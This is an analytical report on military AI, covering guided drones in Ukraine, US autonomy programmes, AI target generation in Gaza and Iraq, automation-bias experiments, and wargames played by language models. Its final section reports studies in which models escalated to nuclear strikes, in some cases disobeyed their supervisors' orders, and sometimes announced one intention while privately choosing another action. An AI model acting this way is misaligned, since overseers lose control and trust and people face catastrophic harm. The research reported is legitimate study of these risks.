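Experts disagree about whether any of this counts as autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* takes the position in its title. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish. They say Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, though they also call that drone "fully autonomous".

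In late 2026, terminal guidance is in wide use, and recognition software is routine in Ukraine as an aid to pilots. Swarms and drones that choose targets unaided are still experimental. Meduza reports that Russia has tested the latter over Zaporizhzhia since May and that Ukraine is testing its own in occupied Crimea. The only firm count of guided drones dates from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it acquired that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine's army wanted guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, but neither army publishes the share it has reached.

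### Hit rates and drones per hit

The most widely quoted evidence for terminal guidance comes from Bondar's 2025 study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It also reports that human pilots flying small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10–15 per cent of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30–50 per cent.

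If each drone hits with probability *p*, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average. A commander who needs to be fairly sure of stopping a particular tank has to set aside more. The last column of the table shows how many drones give at least a 95 per cent chance of a hit, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 95 per cent chance |
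|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical pilot, low** | 10% | 10 | 29 |
| **Typical pilot, high** | 15% | 6.7 | 19 |
| **Skilled pilot, low** | 30% | 3.3 | 9 |
| **Skilled pilot, high** | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| **With guidance, low** | 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| **With guidance, high** | 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

These averages fit the study's finding that guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. They fit less well with its headline claim that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. That is right for a pilot who starts at 20 per cent, but the gain is at least sevenfold for one who starts at 10 per cent and at most 1.6-fold for the best pilots, who start at 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80, so his starting point matches that of CSIS's skilled pilots. On these numbers, much of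 the benefit of guidance is that it lets ordinary soldiers perform like expert pilots.

Breaking Defense went further and forecast "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if Ukraine met its goal for 2025. If half the drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, the average hit rate would be 45 per cent, three times the old rate. For a twelve-fold increase, Ukraine would also have to launch four times as many drones.

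The 70 to 80 per cent figure comes from interviews rather than mission logs. Bondar says several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on it, but some of them sell the product, and soldiers tend to remember the strikes that worked. Crews may also save their guided drones for clear weather and good targets, and hits on inflatable decoy tanks may count as successes.

The definition of an attempt could matter even more. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, and jamming, gunfire and faults bring down 40 before the pilot can lock on. If 75 per cent of the other 60 hit, the makers can truthfully advertise a 75 per cent hit rate, although only 45 of the 100 drones launched hit their targets. The rate for unguided drones seems to include all failures on the way to the target. Failures also come in groups, because fog that hides the target from one drone will hide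 it from the next, so the last column of the table is optimistic.

Most newer figures are not comparable with the 2025 rates. According to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in September 2026 that drones made up 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in a month and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops. Neither source gives the number of drones launched or separates guided drones from the rest, so neither can confirm or correct the 2025 rates. Russian figures are even scarcer, though some of the AI-equipped Molniya drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to detonate.

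Ukraine can still be right to buy guidance even if the published hit rates are much too high. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100. Suppose a drone without it costs $500 and hits 10 per cent of the time, so each hit costs $5,000 on average. A guided drone at $600 would need to hit only 12 per cent of the time to match that. At 45 per cent, the rate in the example above, each hit would cost about $1,300.

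### Has autonomy moved the front?

24 Kanal's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління* (2026) credits new medium-range drones that use AI and resist jamming with turning the war in Ukraine's favour in the first half of 2026, when Russian forces took enormous losses without significant advances. General Dan Caine, the top US officer, said in a speech that guided FPV drones give small units "affordable precision", and that a new Russian recruit survives as little as 20 to 30 minutes in parts of the front (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026).

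The timing is consistent with self-steering drones having hurt Russian supply lines, but also with other explanations. The new drones reach far behind the front, and piloted drones with the same range would have hurt those supply lines too. Ukraine was also building more drones of every kind. And Ukrainian forces found a remedy for jamming that involves no autonomy. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones, whose cable keeps a person in control until impact, now make up 70 per cent of those the Ukrainian National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cables have drawbacks, and the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but its choice would be odd if onboard software had a decisive edge. The evidence so far suggests that terminal guidance has mainly restored the effectiveness drones lost to jamming, which still matters a great deal to an outnumbered army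 trying to hold its line.

Many observers of the war put more weight on cheap weapons in large numbers, quick adaptation and skilled people than on machine speed. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes a "six week learning cycle" in CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. At one point Ukrainian jammers pushed Russian satellite-guided glide bombs up to a kilometre off course. By December 2026 the bombs had become significantly more accurate again, which researchers attribute to better satellite navigation (Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026)). The speed that matters in this contest is how many weeks engineers take to answer the enemy's last change. Fitting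 one Ukrainian recognition kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, which is most of a six-week cycle.

Human skill also remains valuable. The gap between a typical pilot and a very good one is about threefold, close to the gain CSIS claims for software in its headline. The long-range Lyutyi drone, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries by early 2025, flew parts of its route autonomously, but a person usually steered its final approach. One operator described receiving a 15-to-20-page, minute-by-minute mission plan. Such drones can navigate when GPS is jammed by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Analysts spend a long time planning their routes, which often have more than 1,000 turning points to avoid air defences.

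Supporters of autonomy reply that Ukraine cannot field drones in large numbers without it. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes machines increasingly holding the front because Ukraine has too few soldiers. If every drone needs several people, more drones need more crews, and good pilots take a long time to train. According to CSIS, a soldier can learn to use guided drones in half an hour to a day. The shortage of people is a better argument for autonomy than reaction time. It also explains why the Ukrainian army wants to automate everything except the decision to attack, even though УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concludes that the software still cannot fully replace an operator.

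### Replicator and the American tests

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones in the air and at sea within 18 to 24 months, chiefly to counter China's greater numbers. The military had received only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some models were unreliable, that others were too costly or slow to build in bulk, and that officials had struggled to find software that could control drones from many manufacturers at once.

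Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California that year, and that another had hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. In a separate test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain, who was rescued, into the sea. Reuters' sources blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and control software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents.

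In November The Wall Street Journal reported failures involving Anduril, one of the largest new American weapons companies. More than a dozen drone boats had failed in a Navy exercise in May, and sailors warned that someone could die. A mechanical problem damaged the engine of the uncrewed Fury jet during a ground test, and a trial of the Anvil anti-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril said that such problems are normal in weapons development and do not reveal basic flaws in its technology.

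That is a fair defence of a test, since tests are meant to find faults before equipment is used in war, and the engine damage isn't evidence about autonomy. The defence is less convincing for the company's Altius attack drones. Ukrainian soldiers reported that these drones crashed and missed their targets in combat, and stopped using them in 2024.

Russian jammers had already defeated the X2, a drone from another American maker, Skydio, in 2022. The X2 transmitted on fixed frequencies because Skydio had designed it to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern in Iraq and Afghanistan. Skydio told CSIS that its staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and built a successor that changes frequencies and navigates by camera, about 1,000 of which have gone to Ukraine. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that exercises can overstate readiness if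 they lack the stress of a real opponent, and that rapid fielding leaves little time to test a system under jamming.

Another American drone did better because its makers tested it under those conditions. In 2024 Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Russian air-defence missiles and passed on the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Shield AI's engineers supported the flight, and this account comes largely from the company. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the drones, but Shield AI could build only 120 a year.

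The clearest American success since the 2025 accidents came in June 2026, when an autonomous Corsair boat, built by Saronic, recovered two Army helicopter pilots from the water near Oman. Harper reports that Caine gave much of the credit to the sailors who had spent years testing such boats and ran the network behind them. One rescue is not enough to establish a failure rate, and the boat did not have to identify an enemy or decide whether to fire.

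The Pentagon has replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027. In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a command for autonomous warfare. Bondar and Mande at CSIS consider buying drones the easy part. Each American manufacturer's control software still works mainly with its own machines. Ukraine's Delta system, by contrast, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, gives units a shared picture of the battlefield and helps keep their drones out of one another's way.

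## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iraq, 2023 to 2025

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software to suggest which buildings and people to target. This is earlier in the kill chain than in Ukraine, where software mostly steers a weapon towards something a person has already chosen. A person still formally approves each strike in Gaza, so these programs count as decision-support systems. The dispute is about how carefully those people checked the suggestions and how many were wrong.

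### How the Gospel and Lavender work

After Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed targets in Gaza from a list that analysts had built up over years. When the list ran low, the military used a program called Habsora, or the Gospel, to add more targets, according to The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI systems.

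The Gospel proposes places to target, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings. It combines the estimates of hundreds of smaller algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around a buried rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Human Rights Watch (2024), drawing on media reports, says the suggestions included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacked to turn the population against Hamas. A separate program, Fire Factory, helps plan the air strikes and was first used in combat in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research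 institute.

Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day, about 730 times as many. He did not say how many survived vetting. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. At 100 a day, the Gospel would have proposed fewer than 7,000 since the war began, so either its output had grown or most targets came from elsewhere, such as the old list or troops under fire. Reports of the official total also differ. The Post reports a military announcement that the Gospel had helped bomb 12,000 targets by early November, whereas Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* describes more than 12,000 targets that military intelligence had identified.

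Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Their accounts appeared in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers start with records of people whom the military already considers militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including some undiscovered militants and a great many civilians. The algorithm looks for traits that set the known militants apart, then scores each unlabelled person by how closely they match those traits. The reported traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Officers choose the score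 above which a person becomes a potential target.

This method is less reliable in a war because civilians who flee bombing also change addresses, lose phones and lend them to relatives, so a trait that pointed to militancy in peacetime may be weak evidence of it a month later. The missile-recognition program that failed from a new angle was brittle in the same way. The labels in the training data may also have been too broad. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the "Hamas operatives" in the data included civil defence workers, which would teach the program to treat civilians' habits as signs of militancy.

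### Officers' figures and the military's denials

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each, to check that the target was a man.

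Israel's military, the IDF (2024), rejects this account in a long explanation that it updated in October 2026 and in a detailed denial that it sent to The Guardian.

| | What officers told reporters | What the IDF states |
|---|---|---|
| **What Lavender is** | A program that scores people from 1 to 100 | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| **Its output** | Up to 37,000 potential targets | Not a list of operatives "eligible to attack" |
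| **Errors** | About 10 per cent, in a sample of several hundred | No figure, but a lower risk of error than without the tools |
| **Review** | About 20 seconds in +972 Magazine, three minutes to five hours in The Washington Post | An independent check by an analyst, then approval by an authorised officer |
| **Civilian deaths** | Up to 15 or 20 permitted for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |

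The IDF's account of what Lavender does is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Human Rights Watch describes a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was Lavender or used the same technology.

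The conflict over review may be smaller, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. The Post's sources suggest practice varied widely. They said the number of pieces of human intelligence required to support each Lavender prediction dropped from two to one when the war began. They also said that at times the only check was whether the target was male, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without checking Lavender's predictions at all.

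*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post in calling the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". The Post's evidence shows only that such reviews were not universal, and it also supports the claim that some were perfunctory.

All the critical accounts come from anonymous sources, and the IDF has not opened its systems to outsiders. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without that access. It still judges from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

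### What the reported numbers imply

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. That is not a count of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and the officers said the list kept changing.

The figure of 3,700 is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers may also have made mistakes, since they had to judge each person from intelligence records.

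The cutoff score officers chose matters more. One officer said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets, and that the program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. If 10 per cent of the 20,000 people with the highest scores were marked wrongly, and 30 per cent of the next 17,000, the full list would hold 7,100 wrongly marked people, or 19 per cent. A sample drawn before officers lowered the cutoff would not have revealed the higher error rate.

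Even a low error rate produces many errors when militants are a small share of the population. With 3,700 mistakes among more than two million other people, Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in every 600. Doubling that rate would put 7,400 errors on the list. The same arithmetic applies to the false alarms of nuclear attack.

Review time determines how many errors people can catch. Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, 1,850 hours at three minutes each, and 185,000 hours at five hours each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them only reviewed names for 12 hours a day, they would finish the list in about 40 minutes at the shortest review time and about seven weeks at the longest. An army that wanted thousands of new targets within days could not have given each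 one a five-hour review.

More time helps only if the reviewer has information that separates the wrong names from the right ones. If an officer rejected half of the list at random, 10 per cent of the remaining names would still be wrong. Checking a target's sex removes women whom Lavender marked by mistake, but it would miss a son, brother or other man to whom a militant had given his phone. The officer who described the 20-second check said most errors arose this way.

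### Who set the rules for a strike

David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, warned against blaming the software too quickly. "If things are going wrong, it’s because human beings have the wrong rules," he said in The National (2024).

The reported rules were permissive. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said the army let officers kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant in the first weeks, and one recalled that the limit fell to five and then rose again. They said the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. A former legal adviser to the IDF told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The magazine's sources also said they preferred to bomb suspects at home, usually at night, because tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" could alert them when a marked person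 got home. The IDF denies that it applied fixed limits to whole categories of people.

A hypothetical campaign shows how much these rules can matter. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, and each kills the marked person and three civilians. If 100 of the marked people are also civilians, the strikes kill 3,100 civilians in total. Perfect software would prevent those 100 strikes and reduce civilian deaths by 13 per cent, to 2,700. Keeping the faulty software but limiting each strike to one civilian death besides the marked person would reduce them by 65 per cent, to 1,100.

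Omand's argument leaves out what the software made possible. The officers said that before the war, investigating one person for assassination was slow, so the army reserved it for a few dozen senior militants. A decision to attack junior militants in their homes would have had little effect without a quick way to find thousands of them. One officer said that if a strike fell through, he moved on, because "the targets never end". The legal analysis *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. If software allows ten times as many strikes under the same rules, civilian deaths can rise tenfold even if its error rate is no worse than a human analyst's.

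Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of people still in the district by the number who normally lived there. The unit estimated how many remained from the phones connected to a nearby tower. A building showed green if the result was 25 per cent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it. But if half the phones had no power, a reading of 25 per cent would mean that half the residents were still there. Children without phones would not be counted, and a district that was mostly empty could still contain a full building. The soldier said the military might otherwise have telephoned residents, which would have been slower but more accurate.

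Supporters argue that speed saves lives by shortening the war. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the fewer casualties there will be. The Gaza war had lasted 14 months when the Post published his remark. Israel had not won the quick victory his argument predicts, though the war might have lasted longer without AI.

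### A death in Iraq and a missing record

The United States has acknowledged killing a civilian in an operation in which it said it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer at CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets.

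One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent the family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, identified al-Rawi as that civilian.

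When the reporters asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer makes the first weak evidence that AI was not used, because an investigation would find no indication of AI if nobody had recorded its use. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian casualties and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

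The case therefore doesn't show that an algorithm misidentified anything. Maven may have correctly spotted a militia vehicle while a person missed the student beside it, or analysts may have found the car without Maven. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq, but it does not describe the test behind that figure, and a general accuracy rate cannot show what went wrong in a particular strike.

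Without such records, nobody can work out whether AI makes strikes safer. Suppose a military carries out 1,000 strikes with AI and 1,000 without it, and 60 of the 2,000 kill civilians by mistake. If 40 of those mistakes involved AI, the strikes with AI had twice the error rate of the others, but if only 20 did, they had half the error rate. An analyst whose records list the 60 mistakes but not which strikes used AI can't tell which case is true.

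This weakens official claims as much as critical ones. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", but former Israeli officials said the intelligence reports that reached senior commanders did not distinguish AI findings from human ones. One doubted that even the reports' writers knew which findings came from AI. A fair comparison would also have to use similar strikes with and without AI, because a military may use AI for the hardest or the easiest targets.

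Better records are feasible. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. The label would have to stay with the information through to the strike file, which would also have to show what the reviewer saw and changed. Investigators would need such a file to determine AI's part in later cases, including the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

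### How readily people follow a machine

Even a complete strike file would not show why a person approved a bad recommendation. Psychologists study two opposite errors in how people treat a machine's advice. Automation bias, or accepting the advice too readily, might lead an officer to bomb a crane truck mislabeled as a missile launcher. Algorithm aversion, or rejecting the advice despite good reason to rely on it, might lead her to let a real launcher escape or ignore a correct warning that a house is full of people.

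Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft.

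In most of these rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little familiarity are overconfident in AI and that those with more have learned its limits. People with higher practice scores also changed their answers less often. The rate fell from more than 25 per cent for a score of zero to about 18 per cent for a perfect score. Describing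 the AI as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

These effects are small, and changing an answer can be the right choice when the machine's advice is correct. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and those in China and Russia all lived in cities.

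### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin addressed some of these problems by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, and counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

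| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 52% | 77% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted estimate** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| **Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two measures of automation bias differ mainly because about half the rounds in the first contained correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. On either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimates control for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They are fairly uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

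Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that military education had not reduced it. That row is probably misleading. The number of rounds they counted is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which anyone received AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which participants kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, which is not aversion. The cadets probably started with more correct answers and had fewer to change, so there could be a real difference despite the nearly equal percentages.

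The cadets also paid more attention to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The comparable members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' result is encouraging for training, since a good user should rely more on a system that has passed its tests.

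The comparison is weaker evidence that training caused the difference. The Army had selected the cadets, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it, for a small amount of course credit. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice once the researchers accounted for attending West Point, so lessons about AI may not be what protected the cadets. A stronger test would train a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers and compare them with the rest.

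The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. It could not measure how often people fail to act because a machine gave no warning, as when an officer sees a building shown in green on the screen and doesn't ask about the children inside. It also didn't reproduce grief or a superior shouting for more targets, both of which an Israeli officer described to +972 Magazine.

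Real systems can also make their users complacent in a way that a ten-round test cannot. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. The officers' account of Lavender fits this pattern. They said they checked its output at first and stopped once it seemed right most of the time. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software in much the same way. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes shootdown as algorithm aversion, but that crew believed one another's mistaken reports and may never have consciously rejected the computer's data.

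Training individuals would do little to prevent bad approvals caused by procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault in such cases lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. According to +972 Magazine, commanders gave officers this kind of instruction for Lavender, telling them to treat its output almost as an order. An analyst who doubted a name would have needed time to investigate it and permission to reject it.

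## Simulated crises with people and language models, 2020 to 2026

Researchers use wargames to study whether fast machines would make a crisis between nuclear powers worse, because they cannot start a real one to find out. Players take the parts of leaders or commanders, choose what to do and learn the consequences from an umpire. Governments have taken such games seriously. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation.

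Few of the recent games test the effects of speed. In most of them, language models play the leaders and take turns without a time limit. These games can show what a model chooses in a crisis, but not what happens when two automated forces react to each other within seconds.

### People in command of automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020), from the American research organisation RAND, is the main exception. It describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give these systems, and used this choice to show the other side their resolve. The speed of the systems also led to escalation the players had not intended.

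These two findings are more worrying together. A government that wants to look determined without fighting has traditionally sent an aircraft carrier, whose crew can still hold fire. If it instead switches a group of armed drones to automatic, they may fire in response to a stray missile before any official hears of it. By making the switch, the government gives up some of the control it would need to back down.

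RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, if a captain turned her ship away to show that she didn't want a fight, a program that tracks only position and speed would record the new course but not recognize the intent behind it.

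A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Even if automated forces caused accidental escalation in that game, they might do so in only one game in 20. The players might also have escalated without any automation. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run many games that differed only in how fast the systems reacted. The crisis games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used this kind of design in early 2023 for a related question, randomly varying how much the experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI.

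### Language models take over the players' seats

Experienced officials are expensive and busy, whereas a language model can play hundreds of games in a few hours. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual final stages of training. In each game, copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another language model described the consequences. Games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and opening ten times.

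All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to fall into arms races. But peaceful actions remained more common than escalating ones, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Violent and nuclear moves were rare but occurred with most of the models.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported in a policy brief on the study that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. A single model without this training is thin evidence, but it suggests that the training made the others more restrained.

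No people played in Rivera's games, so the results could not show whether the models were more warlike than officials would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The first version of the paper reported considerable agreement between people and models, along with significant differences. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) emphasises the differences, describing the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts and strongly affected by changes in how the scenario was framed.

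Both descriptions can be right, because a high rate of agreement can hide the most important difference. For instance, experts and models might agree that the United States should defend a threatened ally, while the models more often add an order to open fire.

All these models are now obsolete, but the problem persisted in the next generation. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In some simulations, models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer.

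### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, published the most detailed of these experiments in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

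On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores. Occasionally the game simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible could see that this had happened.

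The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or more)** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **"Tactical use" (450 or more)** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more)** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war (1,000)** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

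At least one side reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). That figure made headlines, but it probably needs a correction. Payne counted every move scored at 450 or above, including two that are only threats, a strategic nuclear threat at 850 and a final warning at 950. A side that jumped from conventional fighting to either one would count as having used nuclear weapons without exploding any. When Claude chose the strategic threat in one game, it described the move as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games with a nuclear explosion may therefore be lower. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the same figure for nuclear threats.

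Accidents also inflated the figures in the last row. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It chose a final warning once and a wider nuclear campaign once, and a simulated accident turned each into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which is at least as striking as the nuclear figures. The mildest move they made was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

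GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in only 17 per cent of its games. When the scenario set a final turn, it reached that level in every game, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck. But the deadlines always came with particular stories, such as fear of a first strike, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the two effects. The deadline was also set in turns, not minutes, so the model was facing defeat rather than a shortage of time to think. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one kind of test may not be restrained in another.

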